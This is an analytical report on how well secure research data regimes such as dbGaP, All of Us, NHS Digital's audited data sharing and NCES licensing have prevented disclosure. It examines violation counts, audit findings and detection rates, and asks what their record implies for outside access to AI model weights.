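# How well secure research data regimes have prevented disclosure, and what their record shows for AI model weights

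## Secure research data regimes and the ways they can fail

Statistical offices, health services and biobanks hold detailed records about people and firms, and many let outside researchers analyse those records under some form of protection. A secure research data regime consists of the vetting of researchers and projects, the contracts, the computers on which the analysis runs, and the checks on the output. The custodian is the body that holds the data and decides who may use them. The United Kingdom has around 100 secure environments for health data, according to *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026). More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data of UK Biobank, which holds genetic, health and lifestyle information on half a million volunteers.

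Some proposals for letting outsiders study model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, cite secure data access as a precedent. The two problems look alike because in both, outside researchers want close access to something that its holder cannot take back once a copy gets out. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Whether the precedent is encouraging depends on how often data has leaked from secure regimes, and on whether anyone would have noticed.

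### Why researchers need microdata, and why removing names is not enough

Microdata are records about individual people, households or firms, as opposed to totals and averages. Published tables answer only the questions their compilers had in mind. To find out whether people who lose their jobs go on to have more heart attacks, an analyst needs the job loss and the heart attack on the same person's record, along with age, income, smoking and anything else that might explain the link. Statisticians can make such records fit for release by coarsening them, for instance by grouping ages or leaving out small towns, but this removes the detail. The statistical handbook that contains sdcTools' *Remote access issues* states that no method of making files safe for release meets the needs of serious researchers, and that very detailed files cannot go to outside users without breaching confidentiality.

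De-identification removes names, addresses and similar identifiers, so a casual reader cannot see whose record is whose. It protects much less against someone who already knows a few facts about a person, because a combination of ordinary details can be unique to one person.

*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) describes an imaginary insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California, with birth date, sex, postcode and breast cancer diagnosis. An employer finds exactly one record that fits an employee, John Doe, and reads about his failed treatments. The insurer replies that the match is not proof, because John Doe might be one of the 99,000 customers outside the sample and the record might belong to someone else with the same details. Some specialists in disclosure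 control make the same argument about real datasets.

The strength of that reply depends on how rare Doe's details are. If a randomly chosen person has the same combination of details with probability *p*, and the population numbers *n*, the chance that nobody else shares them is (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). If two other people share them, a match is right one time in three. In a well-known case, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used the postcode, birth date and sex of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, to pick out his medical record. Rocher and colleagues applied this reasoning to the case and put the chance that Weld was unique at 58%, and the chance that Sweeney had the right man at 77%. (The second figure is higher because a guess among two or three candidates is sometimes right.) If the record had also listed his number of children, the second figure would have been 99.8%. They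 estimate that 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique on 15 demographic attributes, and research files commonly hold many more than 15.

The insurer's reply therefore works only for sparse records, and researchers want rich ones. Rocher and Morley point out in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office treats data as personal if someone could re-identify them with public resources and standard investigative techniques. They also report that Guardian journalists correctly identified one UK Biobank participant from two easily known facts.

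Matching records against the open web also no longer takes much skill or patience. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to re-identify scientists from 125 interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published with some details redacted. A language model flagged 24 of the interviews as discussing published work, and an AI agent with web search then looked for the publications. It found the right ones for six interviews, and Li checked each match by hand. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that the interviewees had consented to the release of the raw transcripts. The result does not measure the risk in a table of hospital codes, because the transcripts were public and full of free text.

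### Four ways of giving access

Neither coarsening nor de-identification solves the problem alone, so custodians also control how researchers access the data. The main distinction is between controlled environments, where the data are meant to stay inside the custodian's system, and licensed download, where the researcher receives a copy.

The oldest kind of controlled environment is the research data centre (RDC). The first RDCs were rooms on statistical offices' own premises where visitors could analyse files but had no means of exporting them. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, still runs one, the Safe Centre. According to Eurostat's *Microdata Access*, the files there contain no names, addresses or social security numbers but have no further protection, so visitors see nearly all the data. Only results that staff have checked may leave the centre.

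A remote desktop gives researchers the same view from a distance, showing the records on their screens while the files stay on the custodian's server. At LIfBi, a German institute that runs a large education survey, the remote system has no internet connection and no way of saving files locally, and staff inspect and log every file that goes in or out. Some of the protection still depends on users' promises, because no server setting can stop someone from photographing the screen. The German employment research institute IAB forbids its users to take such photographs or to let anyone not named in the contract look at the screen, according to IAB's *Remote data access via remote desktop*.

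In remote execution, researchers submit a program and receive the results instead of working with the data on screen. IAB also runs such a service, in which users upload scripts, inspect preliminary results and download the final ones after review. In the stricter "blind" form, users never see any records. *Building Trusted Research Environments* (2021), by the UK Health Data Research Alliance, a group of British data custodians, compares remote execution with remote desktops. Researchers who cannot see the data find errors harder to trace and usually need dummy files to test their code. But the custodian gets an exact log of which code ran on which version of the data and when. A remote desktop cannot provide such a complete record because users can work through too many different interfaces.

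Under licensed download, researchers receive a copy of the file and agree by contract to protect it. Eurostat (2024) requires users to keep the file on a password-protected computer, restrict it to researchers named in the proposal, and destroy it when the project ends. These rules are sensible, but Eurostat does not directly observe whether users follow them. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean for the Health Data* notes that people can duplicate and combine copies beyond the reach of technical controls or real-time monitoring. Custodians compensate by making the data less detailed before they send the file.

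Trusted research environment (TRE) and secure data environment are the usual British names for a controlled platform, but neither name guarantees a particular level of control. UK Biobank, for example, ended direct downloads in 2024 and moved all analysis onto its own platform, but had no fully working check on what researchers exported from it.

### The Five Safes

Custodians in many countries describe their controls with a common scheme, the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to a proposal that went to the board of the UK Office for National Statistics in early 2003, for a remote research data centre. It had four parts then. The fifth, safe data, joined by 2008. The five, with one control for each:

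- Safe projects: a panel that includes patients or members of the public reviews each proposal for its purpose and benefit.
- Safe people: researchers take a course in handling confidential data before they get a login.
- Safe settings: the remote desktop blocks copying and pasting to the user's own computer.
- Safe data: staff replace names and health service numbers with meaningless codes.
- Safe outputs: a trained checker reviews every file before it leaves through what British custodians call an airlock.

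A custodian can relax one part of the scheme if it tightens another. Green and Ritchie compare three versions of the same dataset. The version published openly on the internet has no controls on users, so it must be fully anonymised. The version held in a secure facility can be left almost intact because the facility vets users, isolates the computers and checks outputs. The licensed download falls between the two, with some vetting, little geographical detail and no output checking. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton wrote *Five Safes*, the first detailed description of the scheme, partly to correct some organisations' misreading that every part had to be safe on its own.

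Critics have called the Five Safes a box-ticking exercise. Green and Ritchie concede that it can become one, and they mock a government body that declared itself "Five Safes compliant", but they blame how people apply the framework. They also oppose scoring it, because the parts depend on one another (a user's chance of error depends on the computer system, and the system's effectiveness depends on the user's training) and because some risks, such as an approved user selling market-sensitive information, have no knowable probability. That is a fair reason not to compute a safety index, but it means that a custodian can describe all five controls accurately without revealing how often they fail, which can be learned only from the record of failures.

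### One project, from application to published table

In a hypothetical project, a university team wants employment records linked to hospital admissions so it can study the question above, whether losing a job raises the risk of a heart attack.

A research team first applies for access. Eurostat takes around four weeks to recognise a new research organisation and another eight to ten to decide on a proposal. This stage can fail if an applicant misdescribes the purpose or a panel approves a project it should have turned down. The team members then take their training and sign terms of use. Typical terms, as listed by the Alliance, forbid attempts to re-identify anyone and the sharing of login details, and require researchers to give notice before they change institutions. A doctoral student who borrows her supervisor's password breaks these terms, as does a researcher who moves to a company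 and keeps his account.

Next the custodian's staff link the two sets of records, remove the identifiers and cut the file down to the variables that the project needs. They may miss a full date of birth or a name in a free-text note, and the later safeguards then have to protect data that is more identifiable than anyone realises.

During the analysis, people or machines can cause a disclosure. A researcher may recognise a neighbour from an unusual combination of age, job and illness, without meaning to or breaking any rule. A researcher may also photograph the screen. The team will also want to bring in its own code, usually through a connection to GitHub, the public code-sharing site. The Alliance warns that an ordinary connection would let data out as well as code in, and advises a firewall that permits traffic in one direction only. A wrong firewall setting opens the environment to the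 whole internet.

After some months the team asks to export a table of heart attacks by age group, town and employment status. A person will probably check it, since Jefferson and Smith cite a survey in which the vast majority of British environments relied on manual output checking. The checker looks for small counts. If the table shows only one unemployed man aged 30 to 34 in a small town, and he had a heart attack, anyone who knows an unemployed man of that age there can learn his diagnosis from the table. A tired checker can miss that cell, a determined user can disguise data as a harmless result, and two tables that are each safe alone can reveal a person's information when a reader subtracts one from the other.

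Finally, the team publishes its paper and shares its code, and any data left in the same folder as the code goes online too. Under licensed download, by contrast, the team analyses the data, chooses its tables and shares its code on the university's own computers, with no checker in between. A copy of the data may also remain on an old laptop after the project ends, even if the contract requires its destruction. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue from the UK Biobank case that custodians have relied too heavily on review before access and need oversight that continues afterwards. Most of the invented project's weak points come after approval, which supports their argument.

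### A ladder of failure

The failures in that story differ greatly in kind, and the word "breach" can cover nearly all of them. Six terms keep them apart:

1. A rule violation is a breach of the terms of access, whether or not any confidential data got out.
2. A security failure occurs when a barrier lets through something that it should have stopped, such as a login by a former employee or a file that skips its check.
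3. Exposure means that confidential data become available to people not approved to see them.
4. Statistical disclosure means that someone can learn something about an individual from published or released results.
5. Re-identification is the linking of a de-identified record to a named person.
6. Harm is what the person then suffers. Li's list for the interviewed scientists includes distress, damage to reputation and quarrels with colleagues.

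These failures are listed roughly from least to most serious, but a more serious one can happen without the lesser ones. The table with the unemployed man discloses his diagnosis even though everyone followed the rules and no record left the building. The researcher who recognises his neighbour has re-identified a record without any exposure.

A regime can therefore do well on one rung and badly on another. For example, one custodian might run a closely watched remote desktop and catch 40 researchers in a year lending passwords to approved colleagues on the same project. Another might send out licensed copies and learn of a single incident, in which a researcher posted a file on 100,000 patients to a public website. The first would have 40 times as many known rule violations, but only the second would have an exposure, and a very large one. Because the second custodian cannot watch its users,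 its low count may be due more to a low detection rate (the share of failures that anyone notices) than to good behaviour.

Public statements often address only one level of failure. In March 2026, after reports that researchers had accidentally put UK Biobank data online, its chief executive wrote to participants. *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* said that after 14 years there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". This claim covers re-identification and is compatible with considerable exposure of the data. Its value also depends on how thoroughly anyone had looked for cases of re-identification.

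Counts of violations need a stated unit, because the same count can produce very different rates. Suppose a custodian reports twelve violations in a year. If they occurred among 3,000 export requests, the rate is 0.4% of requests. If each occurred in a different project, out of 200, it is 6% of projects. If one researcher out of 500 committed all twelve, it is 0.2% of researchers, and the remedy is to bar that person. Counts of code repositories are even harder to interpret, because one repository may contain a few lines about a single participant while another contains a file on every participant in the study.

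## Violation counts published by data custodians

The fullest public series of violation counts comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) has supplied outside researchers with people's genetic and health data since 2007. dbGaP has mainly been a licensed-download regime, so NIH depends largely on what researchers choose to report about their copies.

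### How researchers obtain dbGaP data

A researcher who wants a dataset files an access request that describes the planned study. An official who can legally bind the researcher's university co-signs the request, which also names a senior IT manager who can vouch for the university's computers. A committee of federal employees then checks the plan against the limits on the dataset, which reflect what the participants consented to. Some participants agreed to any kind of research, while others agreed only to research on a particular disease or by non-profit organizations.

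Approval lasts a year, after which the researcher either applies to renew or closes the project and attests that the files are gone. The renewal and closeout forms both include questions about security problems and "data management incidents", NIH's usual name for violations (NIH, 2026). Users also agree to report any violation within 24 hours of identifying it.

### The 38 violations from 2007 to 2018

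By July 1, 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 access requests and identified 38 violations, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. NIH rounds the rate to 0.1%. Unrounded it is 0.09%, or one violation for every 1,100 approved requests. NIH sorts the violations into four categories:

| NIH's category | Cases | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data submission | 7 | Data arrived with errors in consent, coding or labelling, or went into an open database |
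| Research or data access | 24 | Users broke the terms (13 cases), or NIH's software, staff or committees made a mistake (11 cases) |
| Data security | 2 | A software bug at NIH, and a weakness in one institution's security |
| Publication embargo | 5 | Researchers published or presented results too early, or the embargo date was wrong |

The split within the largest category comes from reading the individual entries in NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations*, not from a breakdown by NIH. The summary describes each case in a sentence or two, along with the agency's response, but gives no dates and names no institutions. Seven of the 11 NIH mistakes were faults in software or file preparation, and in the other four an access committee missed something. Including the software bug in the security category, NIH caused 12 of the 38 violations,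 nearly a third. These cases only partly fit the common picture of a careful custodian guarding against careless users.

Under licensed download, a single submission error can reach many users. In one case, an investigator sent NIH the data of 77 participants who had not consented to broad sharing, and 64 approved users downloaded the file. In another, a dataset still included one participant who had withdrawn from the study, and 49 users downloaded it. NIH asked all of these users to destroy their copies and any analyses based on them. It reports that it confirmed the destruction but does not explain how. Because the files were on other institutions' computers, NIH presumably relied on the users' word. Each episode counts as one violation, as does a conference abstract submitted too early.

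Human DNA data twice ended up in the Sequence Read Archive, an NIH database open to anyone. In one case, the data was in files from studies of the microbes that live on and in people, which are collected from specimens that also contain the person's own DNA. NIH found that the step meant to remove human DNA had left enough in some files for a reader to deduce human sequence, so it took the files down, filtered them with better software and reposted them. In the other case, an investigator uploaded restricted human data to the archive by mistake. An NIH software filter that would have blocked the upload was inactive at the time. NIH removed the data, as did the archive's counterparts in Europe and Japan, which by then held it in their own open databases.

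In another case, an access committee turned down a request, but a bug in dbGaP's software recorded the refusal as an approval. The researcher then downloaded the data without deceiving anyone or breaking into any system.

Seven of the 13 violations by users involved research that went beyond the approved request, making this the most common type. One of these studies also broke the limits of participants' consent, and its results were already on a preprint server when NIH stepped in. Such research can wrong participants by using their data in ways they did not agree to, but the data stayed with the approved researchers.

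Five other users stored or shared data improperly. One uploaded restricted data to a website for sharing open data. The working area had a password, but three people without NIH approval had access and downloaded the files. The user told NIH within 24 hours of finding out, and the three destroyed their copies. Another user gave restricted data to a journal whose editors had requested them for peer review. A third posted information about participants on a public database website. A fourth emailed unencrypted files to colleagues who were themselves approved, and a fifth put data on a commercial cloud service that only approved users could reach. dbGaP's security rules did not support cloud computing then, but they now allow it if the researcher and the university attest that the provider meets NIH's standards.

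(The remaining user had moved to a new university and downloaded data there without filing a new request.)

Five of the 38 cases count as exposures on the ladder of failure. Two involved the open archive, and the sharing website, the journal and the public database accounted for one each. In five other cases, NIH gave a researcher a dataset by mistake. Most of the rest were rule violations without exposure. No entry describes anyone re-identifying a participant.

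NIH's penalties did not closely match the danger to participants. It suspended users for fixed terms of one to six months in 14 cases and banned nobody permanently. The user who posted participants' information on a public website lost access for three months. Three researchers who published or presented before an embargo date lost access for six months. Embargoes give the scientists who collected the data the first chance to publish, and NIH itself says that embargo violations "have no impact on research participant protections".

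NIH records who noticed the problem in ten of the cases. In eight, a researcher or institution outside NIH noticed it, often the one that had made the mistake. One trainee revealed the problem by asking NIH staff how to acknowledge the dataset in a presentation she was not yet allowed to give. NIH itself found the other two problems, the human DNA in the microbial files and a batch of wrongly packaged archive files that turned up in an audit of dbGaP. Both were faults in data that NIH still held. These ten cases include no example of NIH discovering on its own what a user had done with a downloaded copy.

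### Rates by request, investigator and project

The figure of 0.1% sounds reassuring partly because investigators usually file several requests each, which raises the number of approved requests. In a blog post written after January 2015, NIH's *Genomic Data Sharing* gave an earlier count of 27 violations in nearly 21,000 approved requests from just over 3,300 investigators. That is 0.13 violations per 100 requests but 0.8 per 100 investigators, or about one for every 120 investigators. The rate per investigator is more useful to a custodian deciding how many people to admit, though neither figure is a rate of misconduct, since submitters and NIH itself caused some of the violations.

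A smaller count from the same database gives a much higher rate. The Genetic Association Information Network was a group of six early genetic studies that shared its data through dbGaP and had its own access committee. *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* reports that the committee approved 749 of 945 project requests through 2011, and that eight incidents occurred among nine approved users. Most were procedural, and none violated participants' confidentiality. Eight in 749 is 1.1%, about 12 times the rate NIH later gave for all of dbGaP.

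The gap has at least two plausible explanations. The committee counted whole projects, whereas NIH's later total may count several requests for one project. The committee was also small and defined an incident as a compromise of *any* condition of use, so it may have recorded lapses that a larger system would not have. The published figures do not show how much each factor contributed. If the second matters, dbGaP's lower rate reflects weaker monitoring more than better conduct.

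The trend over time is just as hard to interpret. Between the blog post and July 2018, NIH approved about 21,300 more requests and recorded 11 more violations, a rate of 0.05%, which is less than half the earlier rate. By then NIH had repaired several software faults and added checks to its committees' reviews, which would lower the rate, but so would a fall in reporting.

### The 40 violations from 2018 to 2024

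NIH's web page still showed the July 2018 figures in August 2026. Later figures became public after Congress, concerned that foreign governments might acquire Americans' genetic data, ordered a review by its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025) reports 40 violations that NIH had confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024, 36 of which involved restricted data. The count covers NIH's genomic repositories in general, 21 of which restrict access, so it does not exactly continue the dbGaP series.

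| Type of violation | Number |
|---|---|
| Final publication did not cite the NIH database | 10 |
| Research outside the approved request | 7 |
| Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
| Research outside the limits on secondary use | 3 |
| Access by unapproved users | 3 |
| Data not de-identified | 3 |
| Other | 7 |

GAO does not consider a missing citation a data management or security violation. It included the ten missing-citation cases only to give NIH's complete list, and excluding them leaves 30 cases. The "other" group includes cases in which NIH's own systems gave unapproved users access to data, so NIH's mistakes continued after 2018.

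The security breaches are the most worrying entry. The later list has seven in under six years, while the earlier list has no intrusions into a user's computers. The closest case on the earlier list was a weak security system that a user noticed and the institution fixed before anyone exploited it. Attackers may have become more active, universities may have become better at noticing them, or NIH may have received more of the reports. A university cannot report an intrusion it does not know about, and with licensed downloads the custodian has no server logs of its own to check.

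Calculating a violation rate for this period is nearly impossible because published figures for the number of requests differ so widely. GAO reports about 47,200 requests for restricted data in the 2023 fiscal year, of which NIH's committees approved around 78%. NIH's 2026 filing, which covers requests made through dbGaP, estimates 4,430 a year, based on a two-year average. ASHG (2023), a publication of the American Society of Human Genetics, claims more than 400,000 *approved* dbGaP requests in five years, or 80,000 a year. NIH confirmed one violation for every 7,000 requests if GAO's figure held for the whole period, or one for every 650 if NIH's own figure did. The sources may be counting different things, such as datasets in one case and applications in another, but none of the three documents reconciles its number with the others.

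NIH learned of the violations from its access committees' reviews of annual renewals and close-out reports, from researchers who reported themselves, and from whistleblowers. The committees check whether the research stayed within its stated scope, whether publications cited the database, and whether the team included anyone without approval. These methods are good at catching violations that show up in documents. Half of the 40 violations were missing citations or research outside the permitted purpose, and a reader could spot most of these from the publication and the original request. Neither document would reveal a copy of the data on an unencrypted laptop. The mix of violations in the table therefore depends heavily on how NIH looked for them, and the count of ten missing citations to three cases of unapproved access is weak evidence that missing citations are more common.

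NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases, either suspending access or requiring a plan to correct the problem. It imposed none in 21, was still investigating nine in September 2024, and attributed the other two to its own error. It often spared researchers who reported themselves and fixed the problem quickly. Some earlier decisions were stricter. The user of the sharing website and the user of the cloud service both reported themselves within 24 hours and still lost access, for six months and two months respectively. Leniency has a practical advantage in a system that relies on self-reporting, because researchers who expect to lose access for six months have a strong reason not to report.

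### GAO's criticism and NIH's response

GAO's main objection was that NIH did not actively monitor compliance with its security requirements, and so "may be missing violations that go unreported by researchers". NIH requires users to encrypt restricted data and to control who can physically reach the servers, but it audited these measures only when it already had reason to suspect an incident. Institutions that submitted data certified their own compliance. NIH officials replied that comprehensive reviews would be difficult given how much genomic research the agency oversees. GAO accepted that resources were limited but thought NIH could make more use of reviews it already conducted, such as those of renewals and progress reports.

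GAO found that nobody had been looking for hidden violations. It did not inspect users' computers itself, and it did not uncover a hidden stock of violations. Its finding undermines 0.1% as an estimate of how often users break the rules but does not provide a better one. A later section discusses how far such counts can be corrected for missed cases.

In September 2025 NIH published standards that require its restricted repositories to log and audit access and to verify the identity of researchers and institutions, with full implementation starting on February 25, 2026. GAO now lists this recommendation as implemented. In December 2025 NIH (2025) also invited comments on a draft policy about which data need controlled access. If the new logs work, the number of known violations may well rise in the next few years, and it would be hard to tell whether the rise came from better detection or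 worse behaviour. The logs will not cover what users do with a file after they download it.

### Monitoring in All of Us

GAO contrasts the download model with another NIH programme, All of Us, which is gathering genetic data, health records and surveys from more than a million people in the United States. Researchers must analyse its data inside a cloud platform, so it is designed as a controlled environment. According to NIH officials, the programme audits compliance at random, and the platform raises an alert for unauthorised access from abroad or large data transfers. Researchers may not publish findings that correspond to fewer than 20 participants, a rule absent from NIH's general policy on genomic data.

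This design gives the custodian a chance to see a violation as it happens, which dbGaP never had. But GAO was reporting what officials told it, and it states that it did not evaluate the repositories' cybersecurity. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* (2025), published five months after GAO's report by the inspector general of NIH's parent department, did evaluate it. That audit found that the organisation running the data centre had not limited authorised users' access as the programme's policies required.

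All of Us prohibits researchers from downloading detailed data about individual participants, but the auditors started such a download by ticking a box to confirm that they understood the policy, according to the trade outlet DHInsights. The centre said it could not impose a hard block because its system could not automatically distinguish harmless results from participants' records. It relied on warnings and on monitoring after the event, and NIH said that additional controls compensated for the gap.

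HHS OIG also recommended that the platform block users abroad from logging in without verified approval, which goes further than the alerts officials had described to GAO. NIH agreed to all five OIG recommendations. OIG closed the one on access from abroad on April 1, 2026, and the one on downloads on April 17.

The audit shows that, for some time, All of Us users could override the rule that "the data stay on the platform" by ticking a box. It also shows that an official account of a secure environment can describe its monitoring accurately and still omit that nothing stops users from taking data out. It does not show that any researcher removed participants' records. All of Us and dbGaP are both NIH regimes, but only All of Us has monitoring, so their violation rates would make a natural comparison. GAO's table does not allow this because it does not separate violations in All of Us from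 those elsewhere.

### Statistical agencies and claims of no known breach

GAO also examined the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which includes a statistical office, the National Center for Health Statistics. CDC told GAO that, as of September 2024, it had identified no data security incidents related to genomic research at any of its centres. This count covers three very different arrangements.

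The statistical office has the strictest rules. It holds genetic data from a national survey that includes blood samples and health examinations, and researchers can reach the restricted files only at a secure location in its research data centre network. Three separate bodies review each application. Staff do not release results that contain individual-level data, could lead to re-identification, or do not match the approved research question.

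A second CDC centre runs a study of autism and early development. Only members of the study's research network can access the data, and staff visit them at least once every two years to review their data security. For the data it holds from studies of birth defects, the centre relies on researchers to certify their own compliance and report their own incidents. It does not check whether they share data with unapproved people or send files through insecure channels. GAO recommended active monitoring across all of CDC's centres. CDC agreed, but the recommendation remains open, with an update due in December 2026.

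The record of zero incidents covers few requests. Since the 2018 fiscal year, the statistical office's research data centre had approved 12 requests for the genetic data, and the autism study had received 11. Researchers on the birth defects studies had never requested data from the central repositories, because they used their own local databases. If each approved request had a probability *p* of leading to an incident, the chance of seeing none in 12 would be (1 − *p*)^12, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches 22%. Twelve requests without an incident are therefore compatible with either a perfect system or quite a dangerous one, even if the office would have noticed every incident.

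The design of the research data centre's controls is still a good reason to expect few exposures, but the violation count so far adds very little evidence. The site visits for the autism study are somewhat stronger evidence than the absence of reported violations in the birth defects studies, because someone went to check. The next section covers what custodians find when they carry out such visits on a larger scale.

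NIH similarly wrote in its blog post that, to the best of its knowledge, none of the 27 violations known at that point had harmed a participant. This is probably true, since many of the 27 were mislabelled files or early publications that could hardly have hurt anyone. But NIH is in a poor position to know. Submitting institutions replace names with random codes and keep the key, so NIH cannot readily contact participants to ask. Participants whose insurer or employer learned something from a leaked file would also have little reason to suspect dbGaP. And the claim covers only the violations NIH had heard about.

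NIH officials likewise told GAO that none of the 40 later violations involved the six countries, including China and Russia, that the US government treats as security concerns. But those violations came to light through committees, researchers and whistleblowers, and a foreign intelligence service that copied genetic data from a university server would try to keep any of them from noticing.

None of these figures can substitute for the record of the large national research data centres, such as those of the US Census Bureau, the UK Office for National Statistics, Stats NZ, the Australian Bureau of Statistics, Statistics Denmark, Statistics Netherlands and Statistics Canada. dbGaP's rate comes from a system that distributes copies of data, and the CDC office's count of zero covers a dozen requests for one kind of data.

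## What audits of data users have found

NIH learns of most violations from its users or their paperwork. Auditors who question users and test their controls find far more violations, though many of them are minor. The best-documented audits are those carried out by NHS Digital, which held England's national health data until it merged into NHS England.

### NHS Digital's audits of patient data recipients

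NHS Digital sent copies of patient records to universities, drug companies and the local bodies that buy NHS care. Each recipient signed a contract and an agreement that set out the purpose of the work, where the data would be stored and who could use them. NHS Digital's auditors later checked whether some recipients were complying with those documents and published a report on each.

In May 2022 the BMJ, a medical journal, published reporter Esther Oxford's investigation of seven years of these audits. Hundreds of organisations had breached their agreements, according to the journal's press release, *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (Medical Xpress, 2022). In the most recent 12 months, NHS Digital had audited 33 organisations and all 33 were in breach, according to BMJ figures cited on the blog of Digital Guardian, a data security company.

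If the 33 were a random sample, nearly all recipients must have been breaking their agreements. If a share *q* of all recipients were in breach, the chance of finding all 33 in breach would be *q*^33, which is below 5% when *q* is under 91%.

But nobody has shown that the sample was random. NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits* explains what the auditors check and how they grade it, but not how they choose whom to audit. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, says the audits run "on a rolling basis". The reports carry labels such as "routine" and "focused", and at least one audit was "focused" because of the type of computing involved, not because anyone suspected the user. A rolling programme might reach every recipient in turn, or it might start with those who hold the most sensitive data, in which case the 91% would not apply to recipients in general.

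The meaning of "breach" matters more than the sampling. NHS England sorts findings into several classes, and only an "agreement nonconformity" is a failure to meet the terms of access. The other classes cover organisations that depart from their own policies, problems that might arise later, and suggestions for improvement. Even an agreement nonconformity can be slight. NHS England gives the example of a recipient that stores the data at a secure site other than the one it declared, where the remedy may be to amend the agreement. It also warns that a nonconformity does not necessarily break data protection law or put anyone's data at risk. The auditors therefore add an overall rating of critical, high, medium or low, which takes into account the findings and the type of data.

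### High-risk breaches at GlaxoSmithKline and elsewhere

The drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Imperial College London were among the organisations with breaches rated high risk. NHS Digital audited GSK in August 2021 and classed the audit as routine. GSK was studying how patients used hospital services. Its records included those of about 600 people from an earlier clinical study who had consented to this use. A contractor, Ignite Data, also processed the data and stored them on Microsoft's cloud service.

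The auditors listed 26 findings, of which ten were agreement nonconformities. NHS Digital did not separate paperwork from danger to the data, but the descriptions allow a rough division:

| Failures that could expose data | Failures of records, training or declarations |
|---|---|
| Four GSK analysts in North America used the data, although the agreement allowed use only in England and Wales | GSK kept and processed data at English sites that the agreement did not list |
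| Data travelled unencrypted between sites, though over GSK's private network | Some staff had not taken data protection training in the past year |
| GSK was slow to fix weaknesses that security scans had found | GSK had no single coherent register of the data |
| Ignite staff shared generic logins, and access logging was off | Ignite had no record of its processing activities |
| Nobody had tested the security of the cloud storage | Ignite's register did not formally name the person responsible for the data |

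The shared logins are probably the most serious finding. With no individual accounts and no log, neither company could tell who had opened the data, so nobody could have traced an employee who copied the file. None of the ten findings involves an outsider obtaining records. They count as rule violations and weak security on the ladder of failure, but without a log the auditors could not have ruled out anything worse at Ignite.

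GSK accepted the findings but argued that its existing systems already reduced the risk to the data. It cut off the four analysts' access during the audit, which suggests it had not dealt with the problem beforehand. At a later review, NHS Digital closed 25 of the 26 findings and lowered the rating from high to low. The remaining finding was a suggested improvement, which was rejected. Ignite had apparently stopped working on the data by then, since NHS Digital reserved the right to look at the findings again if GSK re-engaged it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from removing a weak contractor.

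In the most serious case in the BMJ's press release, local NHS commissioners let sensitive, identifiable patient data go to Virgin Care, a private health company, without NHS Digital's permission. Virgin Care kept auditors out for several weeks when they tried to check its compliance, and it refused to delete the data. This was an exposure, because the data had reached an organisation that the custodian had not approved. It also shows how little a custodian can do about a copy it does not hold, since NHS Digital could ask Virgin Care to delete the data but could not delete it itself.

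The campaign group medConfidential reports that auditors found another recipient, Harvey Walsh, a company that supplied analyses of hospital data, in breach of its contract in September 2016. A further audit report, published in April 2017, revealed what the group considered at least four breaches of data protection law, though this was not a regulator's ruling.

### Penalties and referrals to the regulator

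None of the organisations in the BMJ's investigation had its access to data restricted because of its breaches. NHS Digital could suspend access but said it preferred to help organisations fix their problems. It argued that if organisations had to return the data, commissioners could not buy services for patients and the benefits of clinical trials would be lost. The argument is strong for commissioners, because patients would suffer for the commissioners' failings. It is weaker for a company that wants hospital records to study how patients use services, because a few months' delay would probably harm no one.

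NIH suspended users more readily, including some who had reported themselves. Part of the difference comes from what each body counts, since an incomplete register is too minor a failure to suspend a university over. But Medical Xpress describes no suspensions even for the high-risk cases. Phil Booth of medConfidential argued that the contracts are meaningless without real consequences, and Kingsley Manning, a former chair of NHS Digital, called the failures to comply "outrageous".

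NHS Digital could also report personal data breaches to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The BMJ asked the ICO whether NHS Digital had ever reported a drug company, university or other organisation for breaching a data sharing agreement. The ICO replied that it could not say, and its website showed no enforcement action against any of them. NHS Digital may still have made referrals that led to private advice or no action, so outsiders cannot learn how often an audit finding became a legal matter.

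When the government planned to merge NHS Digital into NHS England, critics feared that oversight would weaken. NHS England has at least kept auditing, and it has published reports up to 2026. In April 2026 it adopted a new edition of its audit guide. It now states that it may require the data to be destroyed after a significant breach, and that it may report personal data breaches to the ICO.

Several later audits had milder findings than the GSK audit. NHS England rated recipients at the University of Oxford as low risk in 2023 and 2024, and gave the same rating to Cambridge University Hospitals and the University of Cambridge in 2026. A 2025 follow-up of Our Future Health, a large health research programme, also ended with a low-risk rating, although one observation remained open. These ratings do not establish that compliance has improved since 2022, because they cover only a handful of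 organisations and an organisation can be rated low risk while still in breach of its agreement.

### Inspections of education-data licence holders

The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) lends confidential survey files to researchers under licence, with unusually strict rules for the researcher's office. The older rules required researchers to keep the computer off any network while the data were on it, lock the machine or the room, and set the screen to shut down after three to five minutes of inactivity.

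NCES tells institutions that if they obtain a licence, it will "likely conduct an unannounced site inspection". Surprise is an advantage because an inspector can find the data open on an unattended screen. NHS Digital's auditors interviewed GSK over video, which gives an organisation time to tidy up and gives auditors little chance to see the building.

The inspectors check the people who use the data against the sworn statements on file, review the security plan and tour the computer facilities. They ask about passwords and about printed and digital copies. The inspection also teaches users how to comply. Under the inspection guideline of the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the parent body of NCES, an inspector helps to correct any violations that can be corrected at once and records the rest with possible reasons for them.

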